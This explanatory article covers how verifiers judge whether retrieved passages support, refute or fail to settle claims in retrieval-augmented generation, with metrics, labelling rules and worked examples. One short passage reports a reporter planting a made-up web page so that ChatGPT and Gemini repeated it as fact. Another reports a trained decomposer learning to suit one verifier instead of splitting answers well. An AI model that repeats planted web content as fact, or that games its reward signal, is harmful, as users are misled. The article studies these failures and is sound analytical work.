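# Judging whether retrieved evidence is sufficient to support an answer: Supported, Insufficient and Refuted

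## Retrieved passages, claims and the question of enough evidence

Evidence-sufficiency verification means deciding whether the text an AI system has looked up is enough to justify the answer it gives. A verifier, usually a language model, reads one claim from the answer together with the retrieved passages and returns one of three labels. *Supported* means the passages, taken together, establish the claim. *Refuted* means they contain something incompatible with it. *Insufficient* means they do neither. The task matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), now the usual way to connect a language model to documents it did not see in training.

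A language model on its own answers from its parameters, the numerical weights learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the field by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), lists the obvious things those weights lack: a client's files, a product catalogue, yesterday's news. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the missing text without changing the weights. The builder first cuts the documents into passages and indexes them. When someone asks a question, a search program (the retriever) returns the few passages that match it best. The system adds these to the prompt with the question, and the language model (the generator) writes an answer.

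The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who built their system over Wikipedia. They cut a 2018 copy into 21 million chunks of 100 words and used a neural network to turn each chunk *z* into a vector d(*z*), a list of numbers. Another network turned the question *x* into a vector q(*x*). The retriever then ranked the chunks by how well the vectors lined up:

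p(*z* | *x*) ∝ exp(d(*z*) · q(*x*))

In training, the generator received the top five or ten chunks. The formula scores each chunk alone, so it cannot account for two chunks that are useful only together. It also only ranks the chunks, so some chunk always comes first. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) compares this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not hold the page. A semantic search has no such signal and returns its best passages even when the answer is not in the index.

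In newer "agentic" systems, the model controls when it searches, what it searches for and when it stops. This helps when the first query was poor, but the system still needs a way to determine when the evidence is sufficient.

### The founder of Acme

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, a study of how fact-checking systems fail, use a small invented case that will be useful throughout. The claim is "The founder of Acme was born in France". There are three passages:

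- Mira founded Acme.
- Mira was born in Alder.
- Alder is a city in France.

The claim is Supported when all three passages are read together, because the founder is Mira, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is in France. This is a multi-hop claim, meaning that a reader can settle it only by combining facts from several passages. The label therefore applies to the evidence set as a whole.

Without the passage about Alder's location, the claim becomes Insufficient. The two remaining passages are on topic and necessary, but they don't establish where Alder is. A system that detects this gap can search again for the country Alder is in. The missing passage is harder to find than the other two because, as Pavlíček and colleagues point out, the country is the only content word it shares with the claim.

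If the missing passage is instead "Alder is a city in Belgium", the claim is Refuted, because a person has only one birthplace and Mira's is outside France. No single passage contradicts the claim that Acme's founder is French-born. The passage about Alder does so only when combined with the one about Mira's birth, which links the city to Acme's founder. The refutation also assumes that both passages refer to the same Alder. If there were two cities of that name, the claim would go back to Insufficient.

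### Relevant, sufficient, faithful, true

Discussions of RAG tend to confuse four properties, none of which guarantees the next: whether a passage is relevant to the question, whether the evidence set is sufficient to settle it, whether the answer is faithful to the evidence, and whether the answer is true.

Relevance is the weakest standard for judging a passage. It only means that the passage is on the right topic, and it is what retrievers rank by. *Relevance is not enough* (2026), a paper on answering scientific questions for non-experts, reports that documents on the right topic do not reliably produce good answers in that setting, although much retrieval work implicitly assumes they will. In a simpler example from Chen and colleagues, someone asks when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another mentions an award the film won in 2019.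 Both are relevant, but neither gives his birth year.

Generators can answer even when the retrieved documents lack the answer. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. On 300 questions with insufficient evidence, the models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the time. They also refused up to 29.7% of another 300 questions with sufficient evidence, so making them more cautious overall would not solve the problem. These were small and mid-sized models, from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, so the figures should not be assumed to hold for the strongest current systems.

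*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency for a question and its context, before anyone has proposed an answer. A context is sufficient if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. The definition leaves out the correct answer because a working system does not have it to compare with. As a result, a context containing a mistake can still be sufficient. The reader's outside knowledge does not count either. *S2G-RAG* (2026), a system that searches in rounds, instructs its judge to mark a context as insufficient if the context does not clearly support the answer, even if the judge knows the answer from elsewhere.

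Retrieved passages can be sufficient to answer a question and still not support a particular claim about the answer. For example, the Belgian version of the Acme passages is sufficient for the question "In which country was Acme's founder born?" but refutes the claim that it was France. Joren and colleagues ask whether the passages yield any answer, whereas a verifier must determine whether they support the one claimed.

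Faithfulness is a relation between an answer and its sources. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers an easily applied test. A source *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary listener would agree to "According to *P*, *s*". The test allows some inference. In one example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although the source doesn't give his age. The test explicitly doesn't cover whether the source is correct.

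Other researchers use "faithful" in a stronger sense. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also helped cause it. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a passage that says so. The citation is correct, but the model may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and then attached a passage that agreed. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were attached after the fact in this way. A verifier cannot detect this, because it compares a claim with a text and has no access to where the claim came from. Tang and colleagues explain that detecting it requires removing the evidence, or replacing it with contradictory evidence, and checking whether the answer changes. From here on, "faithful" means only that the evidence supports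 the answer.

An answer can be true without any support from the retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system built by Lewis and colleagues was right 11.8% of the time when none of the documents it retrieved contained the answer. Joren and colleagues found that models, now long superseded, answered correctly 35–62% of the time with insufficient context. Some of these answers come from memory and some presumably from lucky guesses, but in either case a user who checked the sources would not find the answer there.

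A false claim can also be supported by its source. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, put a made-up page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, this was enough to get ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to credit him with the skill. If their answers match the page, a verifier working correctly would label them Supported.

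Careful evaluators therefore score sourcing and accuracy separately. Journalists did this for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), rating more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants. They found serious sourcing problems in a third of the answers and major accuracy problems in a fifth.

### Where the three labels come from

The technique comes from natural language inference, the task of classifying how one sentence bears on another. If a reader who accepts the first sentence (the premise) should also accept the second (the hypothesis), the relation is entailment. If the two cannot both be true, it is contradiction, and everything else is neutral. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs, large enough to train neural networks. Crowdworkers saw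 the caption of a photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The workers could use what they knew about the world, so entailment here means what a sensible reader would conclude, a looser standard than logical proof. Basing each pair on one photo also helped establish that both sentences described the same thing. Without that shared context, a reader can't tell whether a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, because they may describe different boats.

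Fact verification added the search. In natural language inference someone hands over the premise, but a fact-checker has to go and find it. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, published 185,445 short claims for checking against Wikipedia, each with the label Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo, and 16.82% of the claims needed evidence from more than one sentence. Their annotators had to judge from the selected sentences and leave their own knowledge out of it. On this rule "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. (Nobody can be born in two countries, which is why the Belgian Alder does refute the claim about Acme.)

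In FEVER, NotEnoughInfo meant that nothing in Wikipedia would settle the claim. In RAG, Insufficient describes only the retrieved passages, so one more search may change the label. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) uses the labels in this second sense and lets the system answer only if the label is Supported. Otherwise, the system abstains.

### Scoring a verifier

The ten examples below, all with invented values, show how researchers score such a system. The correct labels stand for the judgement of a careful human. The last column is the probability that the verifier assigns to Supported.

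| Example | Correct label | Verifier's label | Probability of Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supported | Supported | 0.97 |
| 2 | Supported | Supported | 0.93 |
| 3 | Supported | Supported | 0.88 |
| 4 | Supported | Supported | 0.64 |
| 5 | Supported | Insufficient | 0.35 |
| 6 | Insufficient | Supported | 0.71 |
| 7 | Insufficient | Insufficient | 0.30 |
| 8 | Insufficient | Insufficient | 0.12 |
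| 9 | Refuted | Insufficient | 0.20 |
| 10 | Refuted | Refuted | 0.03 |

Precision for a label is the fraction of the verifier's predictions of that label that are correct. The verifier predicted Supported five times and was right four times, so precision for Supported is 0.80. Recall is the fraction of examples with a given true label that the verifier labels correctly. Five examples are truly Supported and the verifier labeled four of them Supported, so recall is also 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. For Supported it is 0.80. For Insufficient, precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3, so F1 is 0.57. For Refuted, precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.67. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, here 0.68.

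Accuracy would be simpler (seven out of ten), but when one label is common, a verifier can score well by always choosing it. Answering Supported every time would give an accuracy of 0.50 on this table and a Macro-F1 of only 0.22. Labels in real data can be far more unbalanced. Qiu and colleagues paired claims with single passages to train their verifier, and in 14,636 of the 20,130 pairs the passage neither supports nor refutes the claim, so answering "neutral" every time would be right for 73% of them. They report Macro-F1 and the F1 for each label.

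Answer coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that it should not have given. Both describe the whole system, not just its labels. Suppose the system answers whenever the verifier's label is Supported and the probability is at least 0.5. It then answers examples 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so answer coverage is 50%. Of these, it should not have answered example 6, so risk is 20%. If the builder raises the threshold to 0.8, the system answers only examples 1, 2 and 3. Risk falls to zero and answer coverage to 30%, but the system also stops answering example 4, which it was right to answer.

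Macro-F1 and risk can differ in which mistakes they count. In example 9, the verifier labeled a refuted claim Insufficient. This lowers Macro-F1 but does not change risk or answer coverage, because the system would have withheld an answer under either label. Risk depends on whether the passages support the answer, regardless of whether it is true, so the unsupported answer in example 6 would count as an error even if it were correct.

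## Splitting an answer into claims and labelling each one

The examples so far contained one claim each, but most answers contain several, and the passages may support only some of them. A verifier therefore starts by splitting the answer into claims that a reader could check without seeing the rest of the answer. It labels each claim, then combines the labels into a verdict on the whole answer.

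### From sentences to claims

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, set out a four-step procedure that a language model can follow one sentence at a time. Suppose an answer reads "Mira founded Acme. She was born in Alder, a charming city, and named the company after her grandmother's bakery." For the second sentence, the steps are:

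1. Find what evidence could settle. Whether Alder is charming is a matter of opinion, so that word goes.
2. Make the sentence self-contained: "Mira, the founder of Acme, was born in Alder and named Acme after her grandmother's bakery."
3. Identify any relationships that carry meaning, such as cause, order in time or who said what. Here it is the link between the company's name and the bakery.
4. Split the sentence into the smallest factual units that keep those relationships: "Mira, the founder of Acme, was born in Alder" and "Mira named Acme after her grandmother's bakery."

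Without the third step, a careless split would produce "Mira's grandmother had a bakery". A passage about the bakery would support that claim without supporting anything about Acme's name. Every claim must follow from the original sentence, and the claims together must cover everything checkable in it. The model's input includes the question and two sentences on either side, so that it can work out who "she" is. If that isn't enough, it reports that it cannot make the sentence self-contained.

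A claim can include details that could be split into separate claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a method for scoring the factual accuracy of long answers, extracts claims that each describe a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. It keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim with three parts: the founding, the year and the place.

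SAFE, an earlier method, splits sentences much more finely than VeriScore. From one sentence about Longwood House it extracted four claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If evidence supported all but the last claim, the sentence would score three out of four even though its main point was unsupported. Three annotators preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. They were choosing the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, which Song and colleagues had designed VeriScore to produce.

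Some claims lose their meaning when split. One of VeriScore's examples is the claim that a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Evidence could show that he won and that he had the reputation without showing that the win contributed to it.

### How finely to split

Magomere and colleagues tested several decomposers, the models or prompts that split an answer into claims, in six settings made up of AI-written biographies and longer answers. The verifier had only two labels, Supported and Not Supported.

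| Decomposer | Average claims per input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore (prompt) | 22.92 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore (prompt) | 8.33 | 69.8% |
| DAD (trained by Magomere and colleagues) | 8.14 | 71.8% |
| DyDecomp (trained) | 1.66 | 65.9% |

The methods that split answers the most and the least performed worst. FActScore tries to split answers into the smallest possible facts and produces trivial ones, such as that a date is a date. DyDecomp hardly splits answers at all. It correctly labelled 93.7% of the supported answers in BingChat, a set of long answers from Microsoft Copilot, but only 8.0% of the unsupported ones. Unsupported answers usually mix supported and unsupported claims, and a search based on a whole answer is less likely to find the passage that exposes a single unsupported claim.

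This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how finely an answer is split, because the methods differ in other ways. DyDecomp used a different verifier, and some of the FActScore and VeriScore figures come from an earlier paper. VeriScore and DAD produce about the same number of claims but still differ by two points, so it matters which claims a decomposer writes as well as how many.

DAD is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Magomere and colleagues first trained it on 13,700 examples of texts split into claims, generated by a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, then used reinforcement learning on 2,300 texts with known labels. During reinforcement learning, DAD generated several ways of splitting each text, and training favoured those with the highest reward. The reward combined correct formatting, how close the verifier came to the right verdict, and another model's grades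 for the quality of the claims. Training raised macro-F1 from 69.2% to 71.8%, slightly above the 71.1% that the 405-billion-parameter model achieved with the same prompt.

The quality grades were important. When the researchers skipped the initial examples and rewarded only formatting and the verifier's verdict, the model learned to produce fewer claims per sentence, down from 2.00 to 1.49. Macro-F1 rose from 67.5% to 72.7% on biographies like those in its training data but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on FELM, a set of general-knowledge answers. The model had apparently learned to split answers in a way that suited one verifier and one kind of text.

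*CREDENCE* (2026), which describes a tool for checking and repairing the output of any decomposer, cites DyDecomp as evidence that the best level of splitting depends on the verifier. DAD's results are consistent with this. With another verifier, ClearCheck-8B, macro-F1 fell in five of the six settings, including from 59.2% to 18.7% on BingChat. Some of that loss may be because ClearCheck is a worse verifier.

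Even with better splitting and its own verifier, DAD was unreliable when labelling long answers as a whole. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall on the two labels, was 56.4% on FELM and 55.5% on BingChat, where guessing would give 50%.

Splitting can also fail because each claim is paired with the wrong evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), using 399 rumours that spread on Twitter during five news events. They split the rumours into 1,169 subclaims, and annotators labelled each subclaim and marked the sentences that justified the label. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false.

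| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Subclaims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Subclaims with predicted labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Subclaims with predicted labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

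The best result required correct labels for every subclaim, which a working system doesn't have. With labels that Qwen3 predicted, matching the evidence to the subclaims scored slightly higher than leaving the rumour whole, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The predicted labels lowered the score when all the evidence was repeated for each subclaim. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting without labels or matched evidence reduced macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

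Akhter and colleagues' figures don't establish their claim that a cautious labeller, which often answers "unverified", does less damage than one that guesses. With matched evidence, the score was 0.584 using labels from their more cautious model and 0.596 using labels from Qwen3, and the cautious model's results varied widely from run to run.

Another approach is to split a claim into questions. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this on about 5,000 claims, and the model matched systems four times its size across 11 benchmarks. It can answer "not enough information" to a single question, but its final verdict must be Supported or Refuted. DAD's verifier and the rumour experiment also used two labels for the final verdict, so none of this work measures how splitting a claim affects how well a system distinguishes Insufficient from Refuted.

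The safest approach for a builder seems to be splitting an answer into claims that each describe a complete event or state, and selecting evidence for each claim separately. The evidence has to include every passage that a multi-hop claim needs. The builder can then find the right level of splitting by testing with the verifier that the system will use.

### Defining the three labels

A claim can still have several parts after splitting, as the NVIDIA example does. Song and colleagues define the labels by what the evidence does to each part. Let S(*p*) mean that the evidence supports part *p* of claim *c*, and R(*p*) that it contradicts that part. In the terms used here, their definitions are:

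- Supported: ∀*p* ∈ *c* [S(*p*) ∧ ¬R(*p*)]. The evidence supports every part and contradicts none.
- Refuted: ∃*p* ∈ *c* [R(*p*) ∧ ¬S(*p*)]. The evidence contradicts at least one part and does not support it.
- Insufficient: ∃*p* ∈ *c* [¬S(*p*) ∧ ¬R(*p*)] or ∃*p* ∈ *c* [S(*p*) ∧ R(*p*)]. The evidence leaves at least one part unaddressed, or both supports and contradicts it.

The definitions of Refuted and Insufficient overlap, because a claim with one contradicted part and one unaddressed part fits both. The verifier should check for Refuted first, since one false part makes the whole claim false.

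The original definitions also require a single passage that supports or contradicts each part. No single passage establishes that Acme's founder was born in France, so that claim could never be Supported. S(*p*) and R(*p*) should therefore cover anything that one or more passages together establish.

The table below applies the revised rules to the claim "Mira founded Acme in 1998 in Alder". In every row, the passages establish that Mira founded the company.

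| Year in the passages | Place in the passages | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Alder | Supported |
| 1998 | Not given | Insufficient |
| 2001 | Not given | Refuted |
| 1998 in one, 2001 in another | Alder | Insufficient |
| 1998 in one, 2001 in another | A different city | Refuted |

Human annotators can apply labels like these fairly consistently. Song and colleagues gave three annotators claims from AI-written answers, with up to ten Google results for each claim. All three annotators agreed on 82% of the 50 claims that they all labelled. Of the 320 claims in the study, 55% were supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive.

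Search results show only short extracts, so reading the full web pages might have settled the inconclusive claims. Song and colleagues checked 15 of them. The full pages settled one, and two were too vague to check. More searching on the other 12 found only weak evidence against one of them. For these claims, at least, the Insufficient label usually had a cause that was harder to fix than short extracts.

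### Rules for borderline cases

Most disputes about labels come from a few recurring situations. Annotators and verifiers need the same written rule for each situation, or the scores will partly measure differences between their rules.

A claim is Insufficient if the evidence supports one part of it but does not address another, even if nearly all of the claim's words appear in the evidence. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*. The cited passage lists Ledger among the film's stars but does not give his role.

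**Passages that disagree.** If one passage gives 1998 as the founding year and another gives 2001, a claim giving either year is Insufficient. The annotator should first check that the disagreement is real. Two populations for the same city may come from different years, or a later passage may explain that an earlier figure was a mistake, which resolves the conflict. Counting the passages on each side is a poor way to settle a real conflict, since several may have copied the same source. Only 7 of the 320 claims in the VeriScore study were inconclusive because of conflicting results, although conflicts may be more common on disputed subjects.

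**Ambiguous names.** A passage counts as evidence only if the evidence set shows that it concerns the same person, place or thing as the claim. If two candidates fit, the label is Insufficient. This rule is stricter than some datasets. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the answer says that George Pal directed a production called *Puppetoons*, while the citation names Arnold Leibovit as director of *The Puppetoon Movie*. They label this contradictory, but it would be Insufficient under the rule here, because the titles differ and the citation, as they print it, does not show that the two are the same production.

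The ambiguity can also be in the claim itself. One claim in the VeriScore study was that a journal had published a systematic review about nicotine in 2019. The claim didn't identify the review, and the annotators marked it inconclusive. It would be better to include the review's title in the claim if the answer or the question supplies it.

A verifier should accept a calculation when all the numbers come from the passages. If a passage reports that 30 of 120 employees work in Alder, it supports the claim that a quarter of them do. The test from Rashkin and colleagues allows this kind of step, for example to work out George Harrison's age. Pavlíček and colleagues found cases where human annotators treated the evidence as decisive, but a model withheld a verdict because it did not divide two counts to check a percentage.

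A sensible rule for figures is to hold a claim to the precision it states. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, describe an answer that gives the average salary of an Amazon software engineer as $131,930, while its source gives $132,147. They label the answer contradictory, but GPT-4 accepted it because the numbers were close. Under this rule, an answer of "about $132,000" would be Supported by the same source.

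The verifier can use background knowledge about the meanings of words and how the world generally works, such as that a person has one birthplace. It should not supply a missing fact about a particular person, place or event. The claim about Acme's founder is therefore Insufficient without the passage that puts Alder in France. This rule feels pedantic if the city is Paris, so a builder may let the verifier assume very well-known facts. The instructions should then give examples of such facts, because annotators will otherwise disagree about which ones qualify.

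Background knowledge also determines which properties exclude each other. Pavlíček and colleagues mention a claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film. The evidence describes it as science fiction, and the dataset labels the claim Refuted. That label is hard to defend, since a film can be both. FEVER's own guidance on Shakira's nationality uses the opposite reasoning. Evidence of one property should refute a claim of another only if nothing could have both, so this claim should be labelled Insufficient.

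**Claims that something has not happened.** Evidence supports a negative claim only if it states the absence or makes it clear. In another example from Yue and colleagues, the claim is that Rockstar Games had not officially announced a release date for its game GTA 6. The source reported a likely date but added that there was no official confirmation, which was enough to support the claim, though GPT-4 labelled the evidence as lacking. A source that discussed the game without mentioning an announcement would leave the claim Insufficient.

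In four of the cases that Pavlíček and colleagues examined, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site. Human fact-checkers treated this as a refutation. The model's output was that the passages contained nothing about the event itself. Pavlíček and colleagues consider both positions reasonable and the choice between them a matter of policy.

One way to separate Refuted from Insufficient is to ask whether the evidence shows that someone invented the story. Suppose the claim is that Alder has banned umbrellas. A passage explaining that a comedy site made up the ban refutes the claim, because an ordinary reader would conclude that there was no ban. If a passage shows only that the story first appeared on an unreliable site, the label is Insufficient, because unreliable sites sometimes report real events.

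If a passage reports that Mira called Acme profitable, it supports the claim "Mira said that Acme is profitable" but does not by itself support "Acme is profitable". Whoever splits the answer must therefore keep the words that attribute a statement to someone.

### What additional labels add

Datasets and evaluation frameworks differ in how many verdict labels they use. AttrScore, Yue and colleagues' evaluation framework, has three. Hu and colleagues' benchmark, CAQA, has four, as does AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used in their tests. DRUID, from Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues' *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), has six.

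| Dataset | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Supported | Refuted | NotEnoughInfo |
| AttrScore | Attributable | Contradictory | Extrapolatory |
| CAQA | Supportive | Contradictory | Partially supportive; irrelevant |
| AVeriTeC | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence; conflicting evidence or cherry-picking |
| DRUID | Supports | Refutes | Insufficient-supports; insufficient-neutral; insufficient-contradictory; insufficient-refutes |

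Nearly all the extra labels subdivide Insufficient. The exception is AVeriTeC's label for cherry-picking. A claim that misleads by selecting facts can still be literally accurate, so a three-label verifier might mark it Supported.

AttrScore's labels (attributable, extrapolatory and contradictory) are equivalent to FEVER's, but they apply to an AI system's answer and the source it cites. In Yue and colleagues' example of an extrapolatory case, the answer gives California's highest petrol price, but the source covers American petrol prices without including that figure. Their results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, GPT-4, given no worked examples, correctly labelled 85.1% of 242 examples from Microsoft's New Bing. Its F1 was 87.3% for attributable and 89.6% for extrapolatory, but only 45.0% for contradictory. On examples the researchers constructed from question-answering datasets,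 its accuracy was 55.6%. Some of those errors were probably due to mislabelled data, because a manual check of 50 constructed examples found that only 84% had the right label.

CAQA separates evidence that covers part of an answer from irrelevant evidence. This is useful if the system can search again. Partial support points to a specific missing fact, such as which character Heath Ledger played, while irrelevant passages suggest that the original query was wrong. Hu and colleagues tested 25 automatic evaluators, and all had difficulty recognising partial support. After training on CAQA, most of the language models scored above 90% F1 on every label. A program built the training and test examples by the same method, so part of that improvement may come from learning how the program works.

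A conflict label, as in AVeriTeC, shows the reader that sources disagree, and another search may not resolve the disagreement. The label is hard to learn because there are few examples. Pavlíček and colleagues had only six claims with conflicting evidence in their sample of 100. They report that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either the conflicting-evidence or the not-enough-evidence label.

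DRUID records which way an inconclusive passage leans. Two passages that each lean towards a claim might together establish it, and a single "insufficient" label would hide that possibility. Hagström and colleagues collected its 5,490 pairs of claims and passages, taking the claims from fact-checking sites and the passages mostly from web searches. About half of the passages from web searches had no clear position on the claim or weren't enough to settle it.

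Finer labels give annotators more ways to disagree. Two people labelled each DRUID passage, and their agreement was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement ranged from 0.50 to 0.80 depending on where the claims came from. Three labels are enough to decide whether to give an answer. Another label is worth adding if the system will do something different when it appears.

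### From claims to the whole answer

Once every claim has a label, these rules give the label for the answer:

1. If any central claim is Refuted, the answer is Refuted.
2. If every claim is Supported, the answer is Supported.
3. Otherwise, the answer is Insufficient.

Qiu and colleagues use similar rules, but require support only for the "central factual content" of an answer. They do not define "central", and did not need to because each answer in their experiments contained one claim. In practice, a claim can be treated as central if changing it would change the answer to the user's question. If the user asks where Acme's founder was born, the country is central, but the year she started the company is not.

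The difference matters when an incidental detail is wrong. Suppose the passages support the birthplace but contradict the founding year. Under the three rules above, the answer is Insufficient and the system withholds it. If only central content counts, the answer is Supported and the user receives a false date along with the right country. The stricter rule is safer unless the system can remove the incorrect detail.

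If every claim must pass, the system will withhold some fully supported answers, and it will do so more often when they have more claims. If a verifier recognises 95% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it passes a fully supported answer with *n* claims with probability 0.95ⁿ. For five claims, this probability is about 77%, so the system withholds almost a quarter of such answers. For 30 claims, about the number that DAD extracted from each BingChat answer, the probability of passing is 21%. To pass 95% of fully supported five-claim answers, the verifier would have to recognise about 99% of supported claims.

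Real errors are probably not independent. A confusing passage can cause several mistakes in the same answer, so the same number of mistakes affects fewer answers. With the same 95% rate per claim, the share of good five-claim answers that pass could then be between 77% and 95%.

The strict rule, which accepts an answer only if every claim passes, catches more bad answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of supported claims and wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported ones. An answer consisting of one unsupported claim passes 10% of the time. If the answer also has four supported claims, this falls to 0.95⁴ × 0.10, or about 8%. With two unsupported claims and three supported ones, it is below 1%.

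Some systems avoid the strict rule on long answers by averaging the claims' scores. Magomere and colleagues required every claim to pass when they judged short texts, but for whole answers they took the harmonic mean of the verifier's scores and accepted anything above 0.5. The harmonic mean gives extra weight to low scores, but an answer with a low-scoring claim can still pass. If the verifier puts the probability of being supported at 0.95 for each of four claims and 0.20 for a fifth, the mean is 5/(4/0.95 + 1/0.20) ≈ 0.54, so the answer is accepted.

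## What is lost when missing evidence is counted as refutation

Accepting or rejecting a whole answer only requires checking whether the evidence supports each claim. Many verifiers therefore have just two labels, "supported" and "unsupported", and put both Insufficient and Refuted under the second. Some systems lose nothing by this, but people tend to read "unsupported" as "false", and a builder who sees only that label can't tell whether the documents lack the needed information or the answer is wrong.

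### Why failing to find proof is not disproof

Let *E* ⊨ *c* mean that the evidence set *E* establishes claim *c*, and *E* ⊨ ¬*c* that it establishes the opposite. "Unsupported" means only that *E* does not establish *c*, written *E* ⊭ *c*. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that this is strictly weaker than *E* ⊨ ¬*c*. The two would be equivalent only if the evidence contained every relevant truth, which no collection of documents does. A company's files leave out most facts about the company, and the retriever returns only a few passages from those files.

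In the Acme example, a two-label verifier returns "unsupported" when the passage about Alder's location is missing and the claim may still be true. It returns the same label when the passage puts Alder in Belgium, which makes the claim false.

The causes also differ. A claim may be Insufficient because the document is missing from the index, the retriever missed it, or the generator added something from its weights. When a claim is Refuted, the evidence was retrieved, but the generator misread it or used an outdated fact from its weights. Another search might find support for an Insufficient claim, but a Refuted claim usually needs to be corrected.

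Some researchers count any claim that the evidence doesn't support as a hallucination, the usual name for content that a model makes up, while others count only claims that the evidence contradicts. *Music Hallucination in Audio-Language Models* (2026) uses the second definition. Descriptions of music mention whatever stands out, so a description that leaves out the tempo is no reason to doubt a claim about the tempo. The paper labels claims that the evidence can't settle "undetermined" and leaves them out of the hallucination rate.

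The annotation guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which covers image descriptions, instead treat unsupported details as hallucinations. If a model calls an ordinary tropical beach "a beach in Thailand", annotators should generally mark a hallucination, even though the beach could be in Thailand. That is reasonable too, because nothing in the picture gave the model grounds for naming the country. But hallucination rates from the two projects can't be compared.

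### What merging does to an error rate

Suppose a team checks 1,000 claims from its system's answers. The evidence supports 700, contradicts 50 and does not address 250, so it contradicts 6.7% of the 750 claims it settles. A report with only two labels combines the contradicted and unaddressed claims and lists 30% as unsupported. Many readers will conclude that almost a third of what the system tells people is false.

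The true error rate could be higher than 6.7%. If the evidence is accurate, between 5% and 30% of the 1,000 claims are false, depending on how many of the 250 unaddressed ones are. Readers can work out this range from a three-label report. The 6.7% figure is a good estimate for all 1,000 claims only if unaddressed claims are false about as often as settled ones. They may well be false more often, since obscure facts are harder to find in documents and probably harder for a model to remember.

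Merging also makes it hard to tell what has changed between two reports. The table below adds two invented variations. In one, the team improves its search and checks the same answers again. In the other, it keeps the old search and switches to a worse generator.

| | Supported | Insufficient | Refuted | "Unsupported" with two labels | Refuted, as a share of settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
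| Original system | 700 | 250 | 50 | 30% | 6.7% |
| Same answers, better search | 840 | 100 | 60 | 16% | 6.7% |
| Worse generator, original search | 700 | 150 | 150 | 30% | 17.6% |

Better search cuts the two-label rate by almost half, even though the answers are the same. The rate doesn't change with the worse generator, although contradicted claims triple.

Counting missing evidence as refutation matters more when the evidence leaves more claims open. In the VeriScore study, merging the two labels would have marked about 45% of claims as unsupported, although the evidence contradicted only about 5% of the claims it settled, meaning those it either supported or contradicted. VeriScore's automatic scoring does merge them. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a study of language models working in groups, had a much smaller share of open claims. Of 85,022 claims, 77,293 were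 supported, 5,540 hallucinated and 2,189 unverifiable. Merging the last two groups gives 9.1%, fairly close to the 6.7% of settled claims that were hallucinated.

### The same answers under two criteria

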